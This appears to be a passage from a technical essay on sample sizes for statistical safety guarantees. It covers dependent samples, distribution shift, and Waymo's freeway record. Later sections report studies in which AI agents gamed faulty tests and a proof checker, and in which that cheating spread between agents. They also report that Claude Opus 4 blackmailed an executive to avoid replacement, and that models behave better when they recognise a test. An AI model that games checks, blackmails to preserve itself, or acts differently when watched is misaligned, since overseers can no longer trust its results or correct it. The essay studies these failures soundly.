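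They also prove that conformal prediction and a scenario program with one variable give the same region if the engineer matches their parameters. Their experiments show how easily users can mismatch them. With 1,047 calibration runs and a nominal error rate of 5%, the conformal threshold left out 51 runs and reduced the region's volume by 3.2, while the scenario threshold left out six and reduced it by 0.2. The conformal region is smaller because its guarantee is weaker. Its risk has a nearly even chance of exceeding 5%, while the scenario region's risk has at most a 10^-9 chance of doing so. The exact binomial condition would allow the engineer to leave out 15 runs with the same 10^-9 bound.

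Dietrich and colleagues recommend an ordinary test for an existing region, and scenario optimisation when the engineer also needs to learn the region. A test has the advantage that the engineer doesn't need to choose r beforehand. Calibration is useful when the region would fail the test, because it can adjust the region until the guarantee holds.

### When the threshold or the shape is wrong

A calibrated threshold can change the behaviour of the system that produced the calibration data. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) calibrate a filter that hands control to a learned backup policy when the next state looks unsafe. They collect the calibration states with an uncalibrated filter. The calibrated filter hands over control earlier, so the system visits different states, and the guarantee for the threshold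 may no longer hold. They therefore base the final certificate on another stage, in which they draw new starting states, run the complete system from each, and certify whole trajectories.

Calibration also can't correct the shape of a badly learned region, because one threshold only selects among nested versions of it. In a rocket-landing problem with no-go zones, Lin and Bansal found that no version of the learned region met a risk level of 0.01%. After retraining the network on simulated outcomes, they could certify a region with a volume of 0.19.

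Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, let the region's shape change during calibration. Their method starts with a large pool of random states whose outcomes are unknown. It repeatedly picks the state with the largest predicted error, usually near the region's boundary, simulates it, and updates the region. As in Pick-to-Learn, the risk bound depends on the number of states picked. They use conformal prediction on a separate set of simulated states to adjust the estimates of where the errors are. In their example, one drone tries to overtake another on the way to a gate. The problem has 12 state variables, and they vary two to four at a time.

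In one two-variable setting, the average risk bound was 1.9%. The fixed-shape method of Lin and Bansal reached 0.3% with the most simulations. The active method needed fewer simulations than all but one version of the fixed-shape method, and that version wrongly excluded more safe states. The active method's advantage was clearest for unusual flight states, where the original network had learned a poor shape.

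These averages leave out runs that took more than 70 rounds, which Deglurkar and colleagues count as failures. The guarantee also has a gap, because the usual conformal argument requires the final region to be independent of the conformal calibration set, but that set helps determine when the updating stops.

A correctly calibrated region with low risk may still be far from the set of all states a system can reach. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) distinguishes coverage, the probability that the region contains a new sample, from geometric closeness to the full reachable set. If the arm swings three metres beyond its usual range once in 10,000 runs, a zone calibrated on 1,375 runs will probably leave out that swing, but the zone's risk can still be well below 1%.

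## When the samples are not independent

Suppose the camera above the robot arm takes 100 pictures during each run instead of one, and the arm barely moves within a run. After 19 runs the engineer has 1,900 positions, almost the 1,905 that the Helly bound requires for ε = 1% and δ = 10^-6, but each run has contributed 100 near-copies of one point.

With N = 1,900, the Helly bound gives a risk of at most 1.00%. With N = 19, the equation is

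(1−ε)^19 + 19ε(1−ε)^18 + 171ε²(1−ε)^17 = 10^-6,

and its solution is ε = 65.7%. Even at 95% confidence, 19 runs only certify a risk of 29.6%.

The correct calculation uses N = 19. If the positions vary from run to run according to the symmetric bell curve used earlier, Daniels's result shows that at least 98.5% of sets of 19 runs produce a circle with a risk above 1%. The formula for 1,900 independent positions instead gives a proportion of about one in a million.

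### The step that fails

Each position, taken alone, has the same distribution as before, so the samples are still identically distributed. But they are not independent, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. A circle fixed in advance with a risk of 1% passes 1,900 independent positions with probability 0.99^1900, or about five in a billion. If the 100 positions of a run are always all inside or all outside the circle, the 1,900 positions amount to only 19 independent samples, and the circle passes with probability 0.99^19, or about 83%.

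The Helly proof also multiplies probabilities when it uses (1−v)^(N−3) as the probability that a provisional circle with risk v contains the other N−3 positions. Most near-copies of the three positions that determine this circle provide almost no test of it, and the near-copies from any other run together count as one test.

The shuffle in the VC proof fails because a real record comes in clumps of 100. Shuffling the positions one by one would scatter each clump over both halves, which never happens when the halves come from separate runs.

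### Sites, operators and near-duplicates

Successive moments of one trajectory are the most obvious dependent samples, but cases from one site or operator can be just as misleading. Suppose that in 5% of workshops the layout makes the arm leave a fixed circle in 20% of its runs, and that the arm never leaves the circle elsewhere. The overall risk is 1%. If an engineer makes 100 runs in each of 19 randomly chosen workshops, there is a 38% chance (0.95^19) that none of them has this layout and the arm stays inside the circle in all 1,900 runs.

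The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would be equally informative. For estimating an error rate from groups of m runs each, it is

N / (1 + (m−1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of two runs in the same group. Here ρ is 0.19, so the 1,900 runs are worth 95. More runs per workshop hardly help, because 19 workshops can never be worth more than 99 independent runs.

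The runs are better evidence if people will use the circle only in those 19 workshops, and equally often in each, because the sample then includes every workshop that matters. A circle with an average risk above 1% then passes all 1,900 runs with probability below 0.99^1900, even if the risk differs between workshops.

Near-duplicate test cases have the same effect as near-identical positions. Suppose a tester writes 100 cases and generates variants of them to reach 688. If the software always treats a variant like its original, 688 clean results certify a risk of at most 6.7% at δ = 10^-3, rather than 1%. The test set can also contain near-copies of training cases. A region that fits a training case will usually fit its near-copy, so the copy tests very little. If half of the 688 test cases are such copies, the bound roughly doubles, to 2.0%.

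*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) evaluates five prediction models on 84 time windows of stock-market data, giving 420 rows. The five models in a window share the same data, so Poudel counts the 84 windows instead. Even 84 probably overstates the number of independent samples, because the windows come from ten stock markets over about nine two-year periods, and a worldwide crash affects most markets at once.

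### Testing again on the same samples

When a circle fails its test, the engineer may revise it and test the new one on the same runs. The revised circle then depends on those runs, even if the runs are independent of each other.

The correction is simple if the engineer allows at most K attempts and learns only whether each circle passed. When a circle fails, the next circle is then the same whichever runs caused the failure, so there are only K candidates. As with any finite list of circles, N runs are enough if K(1−ε)^N ≤ δ. For the arm's ε and δ, ten attempts need 1,604 runs in total, compared with 1,375 for one attempt. Using fresh runs for every attempt would take up to 16,040.

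Reuse requires more runs when the test results are more informative. Suppose the engineer also learns how many runs ended outside the circle. A failed test then has N possible results, and each may lead to a different revision. The tenth attempt could be any of N^9 circles, and a union bound over all of them requires 9,585 runs.

This count fails when an engineer looks at the positions themselves, because the engineer can then react in infinitely many ways. Pick-to-Learn also tests and revises repeatedly, but it has a valid bound because it follows a fixed rule and counts every sample it picks. People who revise a design over several months rarely follow such a rule. They can't say what they would have done after every other possible result, so nobody can list the candidates. They need either a bound that covers every region they might have chosen, such as the VC bound, or a fresh test set.

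### Counting whole runs

The simplest fix for the arm is to treat each run as one sample and require the circle to contain all 100 of its positions. The largest distance from the centre to any of these positions is a convex function of the centre, so the program is still convex and ζ is still at most 3. The Helly bound then holds with N as the number of runs, however the arm moves within a run.

The guarantee is also stronger than before, because it limits the probability that the next run leaves the circle at even one recorded moment. A 1% risk per picture, by contrast, could mean one picture outside in every run, or one run in a hundred spent entirely outside.

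Calibration needs the same care because conformal guarantees depend on exchangeability, which time series violate (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*). Whole runs are exchangeable if the arm restarts the same way each time and nothing, such as heat or wear, carries over between runs.

### Cutting one long record into blocks

Some machines never restart, so the engineer has a single long record. A guarantee is still possible if the process is mixing, meaning that the influence of the past fades. The coefficient β(*a*) measures the influence that remains after *a* steps. It is the largest error in any probability that comes from treating the record up to now and the record from *a* steps later as independent.

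*Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions* (Abélès, Clerico and Neu, 2024) traces the standard method for dependent samples to Yu (1994). That method cuts the record into blocks and leaves gaps between the ones it uses, so that those blocks are nearly independent. The paper's own bounds need only a weaker condition than β-mixing, namely that a rule's expected loss, given everything known d steps earlier, is close to its long-run average.

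Blocking also gives a version of the Helly bound. If the engineer keeps μ positions that are a steps apart and draws the smallest circle around those alone, then

Pr[ risk > ε ] ≤ B(μ, ε, ζ−1) + (μ−1)β(a).

The second term is the price of replacing the kept positions with truly independent ones.

Poudel's 2026 formula gives an explicit effective sample size for a Markov chain with two states, a process whose next state depends only on the present one. Let p and q be the probabilities of switching out of each state, with p + q at most 1. Set g = p + q and C = g/min(p, q). Then n samples are worth n/b independent blocks, rounded down, where the block length is

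b = ln(nC)/g, rounded up.

Suppose the arm works at two benches and has a 1% chance of changing bench after each picture. Then g = 0.02 and C = 2. For n = 1,900, the block length is ln(3,800)/0.02, or 413 pictures, so the record contains four full blocks.

That is harsh, because the record contains about 19 separate stretches at one bench or the other. The formula makes each block about four times as long as an average stretch so that the remaining dependence is at most 1/n. Dependence of 1/n is still too much for δ = 10^-6. If the engineer divides δ equally between the two terms of the blocked Helly bound, a 1% risk requires 1,981 positions spaced 1,129 pictures apart, or about 2.2 million pictures.

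The usual method therefore multiplies the required number of observations by the mixing time, which is how long the process takes to become nearly independent of its past. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), which studies average losses in the worst cases, finds an effective sample size of order n/log n for rapidly mixing data and argues that the logarithmic reduction is unavoidable. *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* (2023) offers a bound in which the mixing time is only added to the sample size. This bound requires a very small training error on almost all samples, data that are essentially low-dimensional, and a stronger mixing condition.

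The engineer rarely knows β. If the arm changed bench with probability 1 in 10,000 after each picture, a record of 1,900 pictures would contain no change 83% of the time. Such a record could look like 1,900 independent positions around a single bench, with no sign of the other bench.

Other conditions can replace mixing. *Rademacher learning rates for iterated random functions* (2025) proves convergence for Markov chains whose update rule is contractive, meaning that it brings different states closer together. Shalizi's annotated bibliography *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* (2009, updated 2026) cites a much more general result by Adams and Nobel. They proved in 2010 that for a class of finite VC dimension, observed error rates converge to the true risks for every ergodic process, meaning one whose long-run frequencies match its probabilities. But the convergence can be arbitrarily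 slow, so the theorem gives no sample size.

### A claim that dependence costs nothing

Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, states that the standard VC bounds hold unchanged for dependent samples, with no mixing condition. For scenario programs, the only conditions are that the sequence is stationary and that the design satisfies every sampled constraint. The arm would then need the same 20,042 positions as in the independent case.

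The theorem can't hold for every stationary sequence. If we record one position and copy it 20,041 times, the copies form a stationary sequence, and a circle one millimetre wide around that position contains them all. The theorem would certify a risk of at most 1% for this circle, but its true risk is close to 100%.

The error is in how the proof uses the imaginary second sample. Lauer makes its members independent of each other and of the real data, which is legitimate. The proof then tosses a separate coin for each real sample to decide whether to swap it with its imaginary partner, and assumes that the swaps leave the joint distribution of all the samples unchanged. A single swap does leave the distribution of its own pair unchanged. But if the real samples are all copies of one position, swapping about half of them replaces those copies with independent positions, which changes the joint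 distribution. Lauer's bounds based on Rademacher complexity depend on a concentration inequality that fails in the same example, since the average of any number of copies of one coin toss is still 0 or 1.

Lauer also objects that blocking bounds can't reach a δ as small as 10^-9, because δ has to exceed a multiple of β(a). This is a minor problem for the two-bench arm. Its dependence fades exponentially, so lowering δ from 10^-6 to 10^-9 lengthens the gaps by only about 30%. The objection that β is hard to estimate is more serious.

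Lauer acknowledges that the new method does not extend to the sharper bounds for convex scenario programs, whose proofs depend heavily on independence and the binomial tail. That gap remains, and the 2026 risk certificate of Wooding and colleagues still assumes independent draws. *Sample Complexity of Chance Constrained Optimization in Dynamic Environment* (2024) addresses distributions that change over time, which violate the other half of the i.i.d. assumption. For dependent samples, the engineer can fall back on whole runs or on blocks, but loses most of the data.

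### Groups of AI agents

AI agents that work together can influence each other's errors. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code or reporting the fault, or cheat by making the faulty test pass.

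Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, and the effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

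Suppose an operator relies on three agents of the first kind and expects trouble only if all three cheat. If they cheat independently, the probability is 0.07³, or 0.034%. If the second and third agents see an accepted cheat and follow it at the measured rate, the probability is 0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94, or 6.2%, which is about 180 times as high.

Adding the agents' error rates instead of multiplying them gives a union bound, which holds under any dependence between the agents. But the bound needs each agent's error rate within the group, and testing an agent alone measures a different rate. One sentence in the instructions changed the cheating rate. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

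Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours. Each network had one planted agent that always cheated. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Imitation may not explain the whole difference, since seeing six honest teammates fail the test also raised cheating, from 0% to 14%. On the first problem, cheating grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they gave warnings.

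On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. If they were independent, this would bound the cheating rate at 0.1% with 95% confidence. But Vaid counts each agent once per round, and the totals imply that the 3,055 are about 764 agents in four networks. Finding no cheating in four networks only shows, at the same confidence, that cheating occurs in at most 53% of networks working on that problem. Because all four worked on the same problem, they count as only one sample for predicting cheating on other problems, and agents had already cheated on the first.

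Contagion also occurred in a less controlled setting. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems and shared successful solutions in a library. One agent found a way to exploit the automatic checker, and the method spread through the library and later through messages. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that the method was to redefine the symbols in a theorem so that the theorem became trivially true. The group soon submitted false proofs for all 34 remaining problems. Together, these proofs are evidence of only one fault in the checker.

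Agents can fail together even if they never communicate. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that many agents may share an environment, such as a company's code repository, and one feature of it could mislead them all. This also weakens the case for using one copy of a model to check another, and Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family.

A failure rate for groups therefore has to be estimated from a sample of whole groups. To certify with δ = 10^-3 that at most 1% of 256-agent networks will have an outbreak of cheating, a tester needs to observe 688 independent networks, or 176,128 agents, with no outbreak in any network. The networks must also work on independently drawn problems and must not share a library or record through which a cheat could pass between them.

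## When future cases come from a different distribution

Suppose the engineer records 1,905 independent runs of the arm and paints the smallest circle around them. With confidence 1−10^-6, the circle's risk is at most 1%. A week later, the workshop starts using a longer gripper for some jobs. The recorded runs are still independent, but future runs now come from a different distribution.

The samples come from a distribution P, and the future cases come from a different distribution Q. Every bound so far limits the probability of an error under P. How much of that guarantee still holds under Q depends on how much the two distributions differ.

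### Two worst-case bounds

The total variation distance ρ between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Once the engineer has painted the circle, "the hand is outside the circle" is one such event, so its probability under Q is at most its probability under P plus ρ. With confidence 1−δ, therefore,

risk under Q ≤ ε + ρ.

With ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, the risk may be as high as 6%. It reaches 6% if the circle's risk was exactly 1% and the longer gripper moves the endpoints of 5 in every 100 runs from inside the circle to outside it.

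More runs from P reduce only ε. With 19,121 runs instead of 1,905, ε falls to 0.1% and the bound falls from 6% to 5.1%. Even with infinitely many runs, the bound would still be 5%. A smaller δ doesn't help either, because δ limits the chance of an unlucky sample from P and doesn't account for the workshop changing its grippers.

The other bound uses a ratio. Suppose no case is more than W times as likely under Q as under P. The probability of an error is a sum over all the cases that are errors (or an integral, if cases vary continuously), so

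risk under Q = Σ Q(x) ≤ Σ W P(x) = W × risk under P ≤ Wε.

With W = 5, a 1% risk can grow to 5%. The engineer can offset this with more samples: keeping the risk under Q to at most 1% requires ε = 0.2%, which takes 9,557 runs. But W is finite only if P already produced every kind of case that Q produces. If the longer gripper reaches places the arm could never reach before, W is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

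### Rare conditions behind a low average

A shift does the most damage when it makes a dangerous condition more common. Suppose the arm carries a heavy load in 1% of the recorded runs, and the circle's risk is 0.5% in ordinary runs and 50% in heavy ones. The average risk is 0.995%, so the circle meets the 1% limit even though it fails in half of the heavy runs. In general, under a limit of ε, a condition that makes up a share s of the cases can have a risk of up to ε/s, or 100% if s is at most ε.

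Poudel gives an exact formula for what happens when the mix changes but the risk within each condition stays the same:

change in risk = change in the condition's share × difference between the two risks.

If heavy loads rise from 1% to 20% of runs, the risk rises by 0.19 × 49.5, or 9.4 percentage points, to 10.4%.

A rare condition may also be missing from the samples, and the other runs may not show what happens in it. For example, two workshops could produce identical records even though a certain rare job is safe in only one of them. A rule that gives the right answer for one workshop is then wrong for the other, and even a coin toss is wrong half the time in each. Poudel proves a lower bound of this kind, showing that when the samples contain only calm periods, some excess risk remains at every sample size, in proportion to the chance of a crisis.

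Poudel also tested the formula on stock markets, with calm and crisis periods as the two conditions. A classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly. Multiplying this separability by the change in the share of crisis days gave a penalty whose rank correlation with the actual change in error rate was 0.73. Part of that correlation arises because the penalty and the actual change both contain the change in crisis share. When Poudel replaced the real future share with an estimate from the training period, the correlation dropped to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

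An engineer who can identify the dangerous condition doesn't have to forecast how often it will occur. A separate test of 1,375 heavy runs with no errors limits the risk in heavy runs to 1%, at δ = 10^-6, whatever share of future runs is heavy. Heavy runs are rare, so it makes sense to produce them for the test by loading the arm deliberately. Separate testing doesn't help with conditions that nobody has thought of.

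### Drift and simulated samples

Some shifts are gradual, as when joints loosen, brakes wear, or winter changes the floor. The distance ρ then grows with the age of the samples, so recent samples are better evidence than old ones. If ρ grows by 0.1 percentage points a week, a circle certified at 1% may have a risk as high as 6% after 50 weeks. The engineer can schedule new runs in advance, provided the drift doesn't suddenly speed up.

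Simulated samples differ in distribution from real cases from the start because, as Lindemann and colleagues point out, even photorealistic simulators will differ from reality. Suppose simulated runs certify a risk of one in a million. If the simulator and the real machine differ by a total variation distance of 0.1%, the real risk could be about a thousand times as high.

A simulator is still useful for learning the shape of a region, as long as the engineer calibrates the threshold on real runs. Errors in the simulator then waste floor space but don't make the region less safe.

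### People who react to the region

The region itself can also change Q. If the operators see the painted circle, feel safe, and run the arm faster, it will overshoot more often. No run recorded before the circle was painted could have shown this. The safety filter of Tabbara and colleagues had the same problem without any people involved.

The engineer can record new runs with the circle in place. If those runs lead to a different circle, people may adapt again, so the final test has to use the final circle under normal working conditions.

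An adversary can study the finished region and deliberately choose a case on which it is wrong. If such a case exists and the adversary can find and produce it, the risk is 100%, even if the risk under P was one in a million. Testing a thousand random cases from P per second finds a one-in-a-million error in about 17 minutes on average, and a search guided by knowledge of the system can be much faster.

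A low risk under P still protects against an adversary who can only try a few cases drawn at random from P. If the risk is at most ε, then by the union bound, k such cases include an error with probability at most kε. A stronger guarantee requires a limit on how the adversary can change each case.

### AI models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. The test cases and the real cases then differ in the feature that controls the behaviour, so running more tests only measures more precisely how the model behaves when tested.

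Anthropic's report *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) contains a measured example. In a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the instructions told it to first consider whether the situation was a test or real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it had written that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it had written that the situation was a test. This is a correlation, so something else about a run might have affected both the judgement and the blackmail.

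In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. For OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were being tested, and the study found evidence that this awareness itself lowered the rate. The drop to 0.4% therefore overstates what the training would achieve where a model sees no sign of a test.

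If a classifier can tell test cases from real cases in an equal mix with accuracy a, the total variation distance ρ between their distributions is at least 2a − 1. At 90% accuracy, ρ is at least 80%, so the worst-case bound allows a risk of 80% even after a perfect test record. The real risk may be far lower, because many differences between tests and real use don't affect behaviour, but testers can't establish that from the record alone. They can reduce ρ by building tests from tasks that users have submitted.

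### Reweighting the samples

If the engineer knows how the mix of cases will change, the old samples can be reweighted to match the new mix. Each type of run gets a weight equal to its future probability divided by its sampling probability. Suppose heavy loads made up 10% of the recorded runs and will make up 30% of future runs. Each heavy run then gets a weight of 3 (30/10), and each ordinary run gets a weight of 7/9 (70/90). Weighted conformal prediction sets its threshold from calibration scores weighted in this way. Lindemann and colleagues print the formula with this ratio inverted.

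The engineer can also keep every heavy run and randomly keep each ordinary run with probability 7/27, so that 30% of the remaining runs are heavy. These runs are i.i.d. samples from the future distribution, so every earlier bound applies to them. About a third of the recorded runs remain, so the engineer needs to record about 5,715 runs to get a circle with a guaranteed risk of 1%.

The simple bound Wε, with W = 3, needs almost the same number of positions, about 5,730. It requires only the largest ratio, not all of them. However, its circle has to contain all 5,730 positions, while the other method's circle has to contain only the 1,905 or so that remain.

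*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) extends reweighting from the frequency of errors to average losses, such as the rate at which a screening test misses cases.

Reweighting requires strong assumptions. The ratios must be known, or the guarantee must account for the error in estimating them. A heavy run must also be as dangerous in the future as it was in the record. Reweighting can't correct for conditions that are missing from the samples.

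### A margin for a bounded shift

Sometimes the engineer knows only that the shift is small. Robust conformal prediction assumes that Q lies within a stated distance of P and sets the threshold for the worst distribution within that distance. For total variation distance, the engineer subtracts the bound on ρ from the target risk. To keep the risk under Q at 6% when ρ is at most 5%, the engineer calibrates for a risk of 1% under P, which takes 1,375 runs. If the target is 5% or less, no number of runs is enough, and the keep-clear zone has to cover the whole floor. Lindemann and colleagues warn that large shifts can make the threshold infinite in this way.

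The 5% figure is hard to justify. Poudel notes that total variation distance is hard to estimate from samples, and uses a narrower distance that compares only events a given class of classifiers can describe. Estimating it requires cases from the new distribution, but nobody has to label them as safe or unsafe. This helps when labels are hard to get, as with braking situations that could end in a crash. The arm's positions need no labels, so once the engineer has new runs, they might as well use them to recalibrate.

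A limit on how far each case can move is often easier to justify. Suppose a loose camera mount or a weak adversary can shift any hand position by at most 10 centimetres. The engineer adds 10 centimetres to the circle's radius. If a shifted position lies outside the larger circle, the original position lay outside the smaller one, so the risk is still at most 1%. This takes no extra runs and works even if the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new positions is 100%.

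### Adjusting the threshold as errors arrive

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about how the distribution changes. It updates the threshold after every case. Let α be the target error rate and α_t the rate for which the method currently sets its threshold. After run t,

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − e_t),

where e_t is 1 if the run was an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is a fixed step size. An error lowers α_t and enlarges the keep-clear zone, while a run without an error lets the zone shrink slightly. Adding up these updates over T runs gives

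number of errors = αT + (α_1 − α_(T+1))/γ.

When α_t is zero or below, the method keeps the whole floor clear, so no error can occur and α_t rises again. Therefore α_t never falls below −γ, and the number of errors in T runs is at most αT + α_1/γ + 1. If α, α_1 and γ are all 1%, the method makes at most 12 errors in 1,000 runs. This holds for any sequence of runs, including one an adversary chose.

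The guarantee is also weak because it covers only the long-run average, so all 12 errors could occur in heavy runs. A useless rule that keeps the whole floor clear in 99 runs and none of it in the hundredth would meet the guarantee almost as well. The method can also be disruptive, because two errors at the start push α_t below zero, and the whole floor then has to stay clear for about the next 98 runs. Above all, the method learns from errors, so it suits cases where an error does little harm and someone notices it.

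### Learning a moving target

If the rule separating safe from unsafe cases changes slowly, an engineer can calculate a sample size in advance. *Finite sample learning of moving targets* (Vertovec, Margellos and Prandini, 2026) studies independent cases from a fixed distribution, each labelled by a slightly different rule. The aim is to predict the label the next rule will give a new case.

Let μ be the probability that a past rule and the next rule disagree about a random case, averaged over all the past rules. The theorem assumes that μ lies between known limits μ_min and μ_max. The learner chooses a classifier from a class of VC dimension d that disagrees with as few of the recorded labels as possible. With confidence 1−δ, its risk is at most 4μ_max + ε if N is at least the larger of

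ln(2/δ) / (2μ_min²) and (5(4μ_max+ε)/ε²) (ln(8/δ) + d ln(40(4μ_max+ε)/ε²)).

The factor 4 arises in three steps.

1. With high confidence, the next rule disagrees with at most a share 2μ_max of the recorded labels.
2. The next rule belongs to the class, and the learner chose the best fit in the class. The chosen classifier therefore also disagrees with at most 2μ_max of the labels.
3. The chosen classifier and the next rule can differ only on cases where at least one of them disagrees with the recorded label, which is at most 4μ_max of the samples. The VC bound for regions with some observed errors then limits their disagreement on new cases to 4μ_max + ε.

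More samples reduce ε but not 4μ_max, and they can even increase μ. If the rule moves in one direction at a constant speed, the rules in a record twice as long are on average twice as far out of date, so μ doubles.

Vertovec and colleagues tested the method on simulated emergency braking. A car measures its speed and its distance to an obstacle, and the situation is safe if the car can stop in time. The boundary between safe and unsafe moves because the brakes wear and the car's mass changes with fuel, passengers and cargo. With d = 1, ε = 1%, δ = 10^-6, and μ between 0.78% and 2%, the formula requires 119,237 samples and guarantees a risk of at most 9%.

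The chosen classifier disagreed with 1,335 of the recorded labels. In 500 simulated continuations, each with 5,000 new cases, its error rate averaged about 2.4%, roughly a quarter of the guaranteed limit. These errors include unnecessary braking and failures to brake. The car collects one sample each time it brakes, so at 50 brakings a day the record would take six and a half years to collect.

The first formula requires more samples as the lower limit μ_min gets smaller. If μ_min were 0.1% instead of 0.78%, the formula would require about 7.25 million samples, although a rule that never moves needs only 11,748. Vertovec and colleagues introduced this limit to repair a gap in an older proof by Helmbold and Long, but the repair doesn't need it. Their proof compares the observed disagreement with twice its true average, but the later steps only need the observed disagreement to be below 2μ_max.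 Comparing it directly with 2μ_max replaces μ_min with μ_max in the first formula, and about 118,700 samples are then enough for the braking example, however slowly the rule moves.

A more serious restriction is that only the labelling rule may change. The speeds and distances must keep coming from the same distribution, so the theorem doesn't cover a driver who starts commuting on a motorway. Vertovec and colleagues leave that case to future work.

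### Waymo's 270 million miles

Driverless cars have produced one of the largest safety records of any learned system. Waymo reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. By its count, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes (82%) than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (95%). These figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about 185 injury crashes, about three of them serious or worse, compared with about 1,026 and 58 expected from the human benchmark.

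Chance can't explain a difference of that size. If serious crashes are independent and occur at a constant rate, observing three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 7.8 on the expected number, which is still 86% below the benchmark. The record is strong evidence that the cars had serious crashes much less often than people do on the mix of roads where they drove.

In November 2026 the cars failed in a condition that this average hardly reflects. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026, Fortune) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California, on November 5. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless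 freeway rides in all its markets.

In *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department's spokesperson told KQED that the reason was "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment. Similar incidents on May 18 had already led to restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo had begun gradually resuming freeway rides in late July, after the period that the 270 million miles cover.

The crash record and the ban are consistent because they concern different errors. According to Waymo, the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions. A car could drive into every closure it meets without changing the crash statistics, as long as it hit nobody.

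The mix of roads had also changed. Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways only in November 2025, and by the time of the ban it allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). An edition of Waymo's safety page with data to December 2025 compares the cars' crash rates with human rates on surface streets, which is the wrong benchmark for a freeway. Analysts have also objected that the data come from urban roads the company had mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026).

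If closures make up the same share of future miles as of recorded ones, and the cars handle them the same way, the recorded crash rate already includes their effect. If their share grows, that rate may no longer apply. The record has three serious crashes in 270 million miles, or about one per 90 million. If one future mile in a million belongs to a condition that the record doesn't contain, the bound ε + ρ allows a rate about 90 times as high. The actual increase would probably be much smaller, since a new condition rarely causes a serious crash in every mile, but that judgement has to come from engineering knowledge or tests in that condition.

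The cars also change. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo constantly alters its software and vehicles, so the technology may differ from what it was when many of the miles were recorded. The 270 million miles are therefore a sample from many versions of the system, not just the latest one, which will drive the next mile.

California's restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Showing this requires samples of those hazards. To show at 95% confidence that a car enters at most 1% of closures, Waymo would need 299 independently chosen closures with no entries. Three cars at the same closure would count as one sample. After a software update, Waymo would have to start the count again unless engineers could show that the update did not change how the cars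 handle closures.
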